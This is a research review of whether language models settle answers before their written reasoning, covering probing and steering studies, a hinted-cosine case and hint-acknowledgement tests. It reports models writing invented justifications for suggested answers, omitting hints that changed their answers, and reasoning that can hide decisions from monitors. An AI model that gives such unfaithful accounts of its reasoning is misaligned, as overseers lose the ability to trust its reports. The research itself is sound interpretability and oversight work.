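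The results on Anachronisms suggest that this happens. Removing the reasoning changed few answers, but misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. An invented example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the model's initial leaning adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and sound reasoning adds another 4. Without the reasoning, the right answer still has a probability of 95%. Misleading reasoning that subtracts 4 lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 27%. If reasoning shifted the logit by only 1 in either direction, the misleading version would leave the right answer at 88%. The first case resembles Anachronisms and the second resembles Social Chemistry. On Anachronisms, the early answer seems to be a strong leaning that the written reasoning can still reverse.

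The rates also depend on how convincing the false reasoning is. On Anachronisms, an edited chain of thought might claim that soldiers carried iPhones in 1945, and nothing in the prompt contradicts this. On Logical Deduction, the model can check the edited reasoning against the clues in the prompt. The rate on Anachronisms may therefore be higher partly because its false reasoning is more convincing. Both tests also start from correct answers, which are probably the ones the models were most confident in, and 50 questions give only rough rates. A rate of 52%, for example, has a 95% interval of about 39% to 65%.

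A model that keeps its answer despite misleading reasoning isn't necessarily doing something wrong. Cox and colleagues point out that if a model knows the right answer and finds a mistake in its reasoning, we would perhaps prefer that it give the right answer anyway. But then the reasoning doesn't explain the answer.

### Predicting the answer at the colon

To test whether the answer is already present at the colon, the researchers recorded the activation h there on 500 training questions per task. They then computed w, the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes" minus the mean for those it answered "no", whether or not the answers were correct. They scored each of 500 new questions by the cosine similarity between h and w, which is higher the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

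They measured the probe by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5. If two "yes" questions score 0.4 and 0.1 and two "no" questions score 0.2 and −0.3, the "yes" question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

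At the best layer, the AUC was at least 0.988 in every model on Anachronisms and at least 0.993 on Social Chemistry. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on the sports questions and from 0.69 to 0.88 on Logical Deduction.

Gemma 2 2B was right on only 77% of the Anachronisms questions, but its probe reached 0.997, so the probe must have anticipated most of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The models also picked each word of their reasoning partly at random. If those random choices had often changed the answer, no probe at the colon could have come so close to 1.

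However, an answer can be predictable because the model derives it reliably. A model that has detected the iPhone will probably mention it in the reasoning, and could then derive the answer from that text. The probe would succeed equally well whether or not the model used what it had written.

We should expect the lower scores on Logical Deduction if models work out some answers while writing. One question says that a blue book is to the right of an orange one, which is to the right of a black one, and asks whether the black book is the leftmost. Combining such clues takes several steps, and a model that needs to write them down can't have the answer at the colon. Averaged over the five models, reasoning raised accuracy on this task by 9.7 percentage points, the largest gain of the four tasks, compared with 1.2 on Anachronisms and −0.2 on Social Chemistry.

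The details fit this explanation less well. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions (9.4 points), where the probes did much better. The results for single models on Logical Deduction are also hard to reconcile with this explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.88 |
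| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.78 |

Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning but had the most predictable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable ones. The smaller model may have been guessing on many questions. If so, its answers would vary from one attempt to the next, and no early activation could predict them. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the model works out the answer in its reasoning or that it guesses.

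The removal test seems to contradict the probe results for the two smaller Qwen models. Removing the reasoning on Logical Deduction changed none of their 50 answers, which suggests that the answers were already settled, but the probes had an AUC of only about 0.7. One possible explanation is that the models tend to answer "no" by default. If most of the 50 correct answers were "no", removing the reasoning would leave them unchanged even if the models had needed it the first time. Reporting the rates separately for "yes" and "no" would show whether this happened. The linear probes may also have missed answers that the activations contained.

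### Steering towards the wrong answer

The researchers next steered the models with the probe direction w, adding αw to the activation at every token after the prompt, at the layer where the probe worked best. They used questions the model had answered correctly and always steered towards the wrong answer. The magnitude of α ranged from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, and α was negative when they steered towards "no". For comparison, they also steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w, drawing a new one for each question.

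The probe direction did better than the orthogonal vectors on every task as well as in every model. The abstract of the first version puts its rate at over 50% of cases, which means little alone, since strong orthogonal vectors also reached about half. The difference between the two rates was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe direction was not unusually effective in these models, but the orthogonal vectors did less to them, so larger models seem better able to withstand an arbitrary push. (In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason, steering along the probe direction had a negligible effect compared with the orthogonal vectors.)

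Strong steering also produced more responses without a readable answer. The researchers left these out of the rates, dropped any setting with fewer than 20 readable responses, and had to stop most series before reaching a strength of 20. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because they tested the orthogonal vectors on 50 randomly chosen questions, including some the model had originally got wrong. Neither problem seems likely to explain an advantage that appeared in all 20 combinations.

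But the advantage also appeared on Logical Deduction, where the colon contained much less information about the coming answer. Successful steering by itself therefore shows only that the direction can influence the answer. That may be true even if the model normally reaches the answer through its reasoning, so it doesn't establish that the model had settled its answer early.

### Invented premises

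In one sports question, the model had to judge whether the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible. The right answer is "implausible", because Messi plays football and free throws belong to basketball. When steered towards "plausible", the model wrote the false premise that Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows from it, that the sentence is plausible.

The vector is an average over hundreds of sports questions, so it is unlikely to contain anything specific about Messi or basketball. The model must have inferred the sport from "free throw" and chosen a false fact that would support the answer. If the vector had only disrupted what the model knew about Messi, the model might have called him a tennis player, and the sentence would still have been implausible. This looks like the backward planning described for rhymes, in which a representation of the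 ending shapes the words that lead up to it.

In other cases, the premises stayed true and only the conclusion changed. Gemma 2 2B was given the clue that limes are the cheapest and had to judge the statement "Limes is the cheapest". When steered towards "no", it repeated that limes are the cheapest and then called the statement implausible.

Cox and colleagues call the first pattern confabulation and the second non-entailment. They gave GPT-5-mini the question, the right answer and the steered response, and asked it whether the response contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed.

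| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

The two patterns suggest that steering affects the answer by different routes. In confabulation, it could act through the text, with the false premise leading to the wrong answer. In non-entailment, it must act some other way, since the text supports the original answer. Wan, Jia and Li found signs of both routes without steering in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). They estimated a model's initial belief from the probabilities it gives when it answers directly. This belief was correlated both with the reasoning the model wrote and with how it used that reasoning to reach an answer.

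Cox and colleagues also use the two patterns to argue against simpler explanations of their steering results. If steering had only damaged the model's ability to reason, the model should not have produced coherent arguments for the wrong answer. If steering had changed the answer only by changing the reasoning, the model should not have contradicted true premises.

Many responses fit neither pattern. The researchers had GPT-5-mini relabel a random sample of 200 to check its consistency. It had originally classed 108 of these as hallucination (false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them), 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. The 5 "sound" labels were mistakes, because every final answer was wrong. Hallucination became more common as steering grew stronger, which is consistent with steering damaging the model generally, so the weaker settings are probably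 better evidence of how a model treats an early answer.

The labels are also somewhat unstable. The second round gave the same label in 81.5% of cases, but 24 of the 87 labels that were first confabulation or non-entailment changed to hallucination. Some labels depend on opinion. One response defended "telling on people" by likening it to whistleblowing, and GPT-5-mini counted this as a false premise, though few people would consider it as clearly false as the claim that Messi is a basketball player.

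### The vector is still there at the answer

The main difficulty is that the researchers added the vector at every token the model generated, including those of the final answer. In the example about limes, the model may have reasoned normally and then answered wrongly because the vector pushed it towards "no" as it gave its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this, and while they regard the direction as causal and meaningful, they leave open whether steering changes anything the model had settled before its reasoning.

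The vector could not have pushed the model towards an answer by favouring a fixed token, because the letter comes first and either letter can mean yes. It would have to favour the meaning, yes or no, and the model would then have to find the matching letter. That makes the direction more interesting, but it doesn't show when the model normally uses the direction.

The Messi example has the same problem. The vector was also present just before the model named his sport, so its push towards "plausible" at that point could have led the model to pick the sport that fits the sentence, even if the model had planned nothing at the colon.

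Cox and colleagues suggest turning off the vector before the phrase that introduces the answer. If the answer still changed, the cause couldn't be the vector acting directly on the model as it wrote the answer. But the vector would still have acted throughout the reasoning, so this test would not isolate the effect of the model's state before the reasoning began.

To test whether the model's state before the reasoning influences the answer, one would have to change the activation at the colon alone and let the model write everything after it without further intervention. Later tokens could still access the changed activation through attention, as they do when researchers steer a rhyme at a single position. If the change altered the answer more often than orthogonal vectors did, the state before the reasoning would have influenced it.

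Two further runs could test whether the activation at the colon influences the answer through the written reasoning, by another route, or both. In the first, the researchers would paste the altered reasoning into an untouched run and let the model answer. A changed answer would show that the text is enough to carry the influence. In the second, they would change the activation but keep the original reasoning word for word. If the answer still changed, the influence must have bypassed the wording.

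If changing the activation at the colon didn't change the answer, the result would be harder to interpret. The model could have stored its judgement at several tokens, such as the end of the sentence about Messi and the answer options after it, or it could judge the sentence again while reasoning. Changing all the tokens after the sentence would address the first possibility. The experiment should also use the difference of means rather than an activation copied from a single question about, say, Stephen Curry. That activation might also encode the fact that Curry plays basketball, and the model might then change its answer because of an honest mistake about the athlete.

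*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) offers a way to measure the other side of the question, how much the answer depends on the activations at the reasoning tokens. The researchers run the same question with reasoning (x_c) and without it (x_n), and copy the activations from the second run into the first at the positions of the reasoning. They then measure how much less likely a reference answer y becomes:

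drop = max(0, log P(y | x_c) − log P(y | x_c after patching))

For example, if patching lowered the probability of the answer from 90% to 30%, the drop would be ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. The control is to patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. This is necessary because the formula counts any increase in probability as zero, so even random changes give an average drop above zero. Combined with a change at the colon alone, this measure could show whether an answer that is predictable early still depends on the reasoning.

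*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) predicts, before a model begins to reason, whether it will call an external tool. The study has the same limitation because it also keeps adding its vector while the model writes.

### A concept of "implausible"

Cox and colleagues doubt that the direction represents anything like "my answer is A". A model may well have a feature for "implausible" in general, but it is unlikely to have one for the claim that a particular sentence about Messi is implausible. If the general feature is active after the model reads that sentence, an observer can infer the answer.

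Multiplying each direction by the logit matrix W_U shows which words it promotes. None of the listed words is an answer letter. In three of the five models, the "yes" direction on Anachronisms promotes "impossible". The "no" direction for sports promotes "unlikely" in Gemma 2 2B and "incompatible" in several Qwen models. On Social Chemistry, the Qwen models' "no" directions promote words such as "inappropriate" and "unacceptable".

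However, many tokens in the lists mean nothing in this context, such as "awtextra" and "vorschaubild", even though the researchers kept only tokens made up of letters. For Gemma 2 2B on Anachronisms, the top words for "yes" include "severe" and "heavy", which have no obvious connection with the task. With five words in each list, it is easy to notice the ones that fit. Applying a probe from one task to another would be a stronger check. If the sports direction represents "implausible", it should also separate sentences with anachronisms from those without, with the sign reversed.

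This interpretation also makes "pre-committed answer" seem somewhat too strong. A representation of "impossible" at the colon may only be the model's reaction to the sentence it has just read, one it would form even if nobody asked for an answer. It would count as a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense if it caused the later answer and helped shape the reasoning in between. The probes show that this reaction nearly always agrees with the final answer on two of the four tasks. The steering results make a causal role plausible, but only an intervention made solely before the reasoning begins could establish it.

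### Walking to the car wash

An early answer does the most harm when it is wrong and the reasoning fails to correct it. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied one such case in Qwen3-8B. The user wants to get a car washed at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Across 210 responses, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear answer in the other 6. Telling it that the car was parked in the driveway hardly helped.

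To look for an early answer, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. It needed no new training for this task, but its answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Jo gave it activations that included the recommendation itself, it correctly answered "walk" in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive.

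With the better question, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses at the point just before the recommendation, compared with only 4 of 23 cases on activations from unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. Jo tentatively suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it.

These readings come from just before the recommendation, when the model had often already written a good deal of reasoning. At the very start of the response, the oracle answered "walk" in 6 of the 16 cases that ended in that recommendation, compared with 4 of 23 unrelated prompts. A difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Jo calls the results preliminary, and they fit an answer formed during the reasoning about as well as one settled beforehand.

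## Hinted answers and models trained to reason

An early answer is easier to study when researchers supply it themselves. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that includes the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. They wrote in the prompt that the user had solved the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out steps that led to 4, and the researchers traced the source of one number in those steps.

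### From 4 back to 0.8

The calculation multiplies the cosine by 5. Anyone solving it properly would find the cosine first and the product second. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, but the attribution graph for the digit 8 runs in the opposite direction. It starts with features for "4", which come from the user's suggestion, and features for "5", which come both from the problem and from the words "Multiplying this by 5" in the model's own response. Together with features for dividing by 5, they activate a group labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", which in turn activates "say 8". In effect, the model solved

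5x = 4, so x = 4/5 = 0.8

and wrote x down as the cosine. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so the invented number is wrong but not obviously so.

This is backward planning, because the representation of the final answer produces an earlier number from which that answer follows. It resembles the rabbit couplet, where the planned rhyme led to a comparison that could end in "rabbit". The influence is more specific here, since 0.8 is the only value that makes the product 4. However, the user supplied the 4, so the example doesn't show that Haiku can settle on an answer of its own in advance. The model had also already written that it would multiply by 5, so the graph covers only the last part of the working.

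The researchers tested the graph by suppressing each group of features in turn. Suppressing any group weakened the groups that depend on it. Suppressing "4 / 5 → 0.8" or "say 8" made the model less likely to write a number beginning with 8, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the response away from 0.8.

They then changed the user's suggestion, which is a simpler test because it needs no features. Haiku consistently wrote reasoning that ended at whichever answer the user had suggested. This makes it unlikely that "4" merely promotes "8" by association, since such an association would not produce a suitable number for every hint.

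The researchers compared this with a problem that Haiku can solve, in which the square root of 0.64 replaces the cosine. The intermediate value is again 0.8, but the graph shows that the model got it from the square root of 64. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku expressed some doubt along the way but always found the right root and final answer. The same number can therefore appear in two similar pieces of working for different reasons, which would be hard to tell apart from the text alone.

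In a third case, Haiku had to find cos(23423) without a hint. It claimed to use a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues think it guessed, though they can't rule out that their method missed a computation. A guess could still make use of the fact that cosines of random angles cluster near 1 and −1. About 29% of them are above 0.9 or below −0.9, although those ranges make up only a tenth of the possible values.

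The three cases are good evidence that a model can work backwards from a suggested answer, but they don't show how often it does. The researchers call the example somewhat artificial and had a clear guess about the result before they looked. Their graphs don't show why Haiku attended to the hint in one problem and not in the other, because the method treats attention as fixed.

### How often models mention a hint

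Tests without access to activations cover many more questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this kind of test. Turpin's group added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or solved examples whose correct options followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written explanations did not mention them.

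Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward disclosed them less than 2% of the time.

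Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, and counted only the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates in Chen and colleagues' two models are not typical of all reasoning models. The figures depend somewhat on how the cases are classified, since three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would miss most of them.

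These tests show that a hint affected the answer and whether the model mentioned it, but not how the hint affected the reasoning. A model might work backwards from the suggested option, as Haiku did, or it might consider that option first, find a good argument for it and write the argument down. In the second case, the written argument would be a cause of the answer even though the model doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

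### Steering models trained to reason

The five models in the main experiments of Cox and colleagues were trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reasoning that ends in a correct answer, so the reasoning text is more likely to become part of the computation.

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI. Just before the reasoning began, the probe could predict the answers to the anachronism questions with an AUC above 0.9. On the other three tasks, it did considerably worse than in the instruction-tuned models. Steering had a negligible effect, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model works out its answer mostly in the chain of thought and depends less on its state before the reasoning begins.

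The failure may also be due to the model's architecture. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture called for a different technique. If the method works poorly on this architecture, its failure is little evidence about how the model reaches its answers.

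Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They tried to predict whether each model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A linear probe on the activation just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

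In between, the probe became much less accurate, with a low point about 5% of the way through the reasoning. The models may have reconsidered, but a probe that reads one token at a time could also miss a decision that is still available at an earlier token.

The researchers steered with the difference of means between "tool" and "no tool" decisions. The table gives the share of 100 decisions that changed at the highest steering strength.

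| Model and benchmark | Steering | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Away from the tool | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Towards the tool | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Away from the tool | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Towards the tool | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Away from the tool | 11% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Towards the tool | 21% | – |
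| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Away from the tool | 58% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Towards the tool | 79% | – |

A vector of similar length that separates true from false statements in an unrelated task changed no decisions, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the result. But the vector stayed on throughout the response, as in the main experiments of Cox and colleagues, so the same doubt about timing applies.

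Comparing the last two columns is more informative about the role of the text. In three of the four comparisons, steering was about twice as effective or more when Qwen3-4B reasoned first. Reasoning should not have made the decision easier to change if the decision was already fixed and the reasoning had no effect on it. Steering may slightly bias one sentence, which then biases the next. But the vector also acts on many more tokens when the response is longer, which could produce the same result even if the wording had no effect.

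The altered reasoning usually supported the altered decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available function set the volume, the unsteered model said it couldn't play songs. When steered towards the tool, it treated the volume function as if it could play the song and set the volume to 100. Two language models judged such pairs of responses. They agreed on 58 changed decisions for Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and classed 53 of these as relying on invented facts, default values or intentions. Steering away from the tool more often led to long hedging. In one case, the model kept questioning whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it until it asked the user for one.

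### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether an answer is available early seems to depend a good deal on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671B parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, to compare two sets of multiple-choice questions. Most questions in the first set, MMLU-Redux, can be answered by recalling facts. The second set, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps.

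The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

- An attention probe takes a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far, with weights that it learns, and predicts the answer from the average.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning at that point and has the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option that the model seems to favour, or says that it can't tell.

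Averaging made the probe much more accurate. On R1's MMLU responses, the attention probe was right 88% of the time across all positions, compared with 32% for a linear probe on a single token and about 28% for guessing. A model can therefore hold information about its answer without repeating it at every token, which supports the second explanation for the dip that Esakkiraja and colleagues found.

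On MMLU, both the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could name an option. In one example, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

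On GPQA, all three methods started lower and improved gradually. The researchers measured the contrast by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the text went on. If the probe rose from 90% to 100% accuracy while the monitor rose from 20% to 100%, the slopes would be 0.1 and 0.8, and the difference would be 0.7. A difference near 0 means the text reveals the answer about as fast as it becomes available inside the model.

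| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is very clear for R1 but less so for GPT-OSS, whose figure for the hard questions is still about half that for the easy ones. Even R1's hard cases contain some early information. At the start of R1's reasoning on GPQA, the probe, forced answering or both were right for about 60% of questions. Two independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 44% of the time.

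The monitor's instructions also enlarge the gap on easy questions, because the monitor was not allowed to solve the question itself and had to say it couldn't tell unless the text clearly favoured an option. A human reader who knew what "New World Order" meant could have predicted R1's answer without reading its reasoning. The gap therefore measures how late the text clearly favours an answer, which is not quite the same as how well the text hides one.

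Which questions are easy also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, a probe could read the answer early in the full-sized R1's reasoning. In a 1.5B model trained on R1's outputs, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Smaller models seem to need the written steps for questions that larger ones can answer from memory.

Some of the hesitation in the text is genuine. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in MMLU responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in the others. In a question about Python, the probe predicted an answer that fits Python 2 until step 38, when the model identified the question as being about Python 3. The text and the probe's prediction then changed together. But across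 many responses, the researchers found no consistent order between changes in the probe's predictions and changes of direction in the text.

Decisions about harmful requests seem to behave more like the easy questions. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied whether four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS 20B, would comply or refuse. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations mostly led to the same decision. Later passages often seemed to waver between complying and refusing, but in most of them the chance of one outcome was already at least 95%.

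The paper concludes that the reasoning is largely justification after the fact. However, the first fifth of the reasoning may have influenced the answer, so an answer that is fixed by then was not necessarily fixed at the start. The comparison with reasoning switched off also shows that the reasoning text has some effect. Reasoning tended to make three models comply too much, while it moved GPT-OSS 20B towards refusing too much. No model consistently improved on both kinds of error, so the reasoning changed how cautious the models were more than how well they judged the requests.

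### Knowing when to stop

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" and start again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether activations contain information about which of these intermediate answers are correct. They studied five models trained on R1's written reasoning and one, QwQ-32B, trained by reinforcement learning. They split each response wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and trained a small probe on the last activation of each attempt.

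The probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for the best model on hard competition problems. A probe trained on one set of school maths problems also worked on another, but probes transferred poorly from maths to logic puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict, before an 8B model had written its next answer, whether that answer would be correct. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt, 69% halfway through and 79% at best. The early figure is hard to judge because many of the datasets contain far more right answers than wrong ones, and because this probe, like Dong and colleagues' probe for correctness, may only recognise difficult problems. Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only whether the model was likely to be right, not which answer it would give.

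Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right but don't make good use of this information. A probe can therefore find information that the model largely fails to use, at least in determining whether to continue.

Boppana and colleagues saved more tokens with R1 by taking the probe's answer as soon as the probe's confidence reached a threshold. On MMLU, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, with a lower threshold, they saved 50% and again kept 97%. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. The GPQA figure of 50% suggests that even when a model needs to reason, it often continues for some time after it has the answer.

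### Justification, check or computation

Given these findings, written reasoning may justify an answer the model has already reached, check a first guess, or be where the model computes the answer.

The hinted cosine is the best evidence that a model's written steps can be a justification for an answer it already has, because the graph shows the answer producing the step that supposedly led to it. Cox and colleagues explain that training might encourage something similar without a hint, because deriving an answer from scratch wastes effort when the model is already confident in it and it is usually right.

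An early answer that agrees with the final one fits the second reading just as well. Suppose a model's first guess is right on 90 of 100 questions, and its reasoning corrects five of the ten mistakes. The reasoning has halved the errors, but the first guess and the final answer still match in 95 cases, so a probe that read the guess perfectly would make the reasoning look almost useless. To find out whether the reasoning works as a check, researchers need to look at the cases where the first guess was wrong.

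The third reading most easily explains R1's results on GPQA, because the answer becomes available about as fast as the text reveals it. If all of the reasoning were justification, large gains from it on hard problems would be hard to explain. But the computation could also take place mainly in the activations while the text develops alongside it, and Boppana and colleagues did not test this by editing the reasoning or steering the model.

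A model can settle on an answer early without revealing it, so written reasoning that still seems to weigh the options is poor evidence that the model is undecided. People who monitor that reasoning may learn of a decision only after the model has made it, and the reasons they read may not be the ones that produced it.

All three readings may be right for different questions, and perhaps for different parts of the same response. Researchers could help tell them apart by changing a reasoning model's activations only before it starts to write, and by testing easy and hard questions separately. If an early answer controls the outcome, the change should carry through to the final answer on easy questions. On hard ones, the reasoning should more often bring the model back to its original answer. None of these studies has run that test on a model trained to reason.
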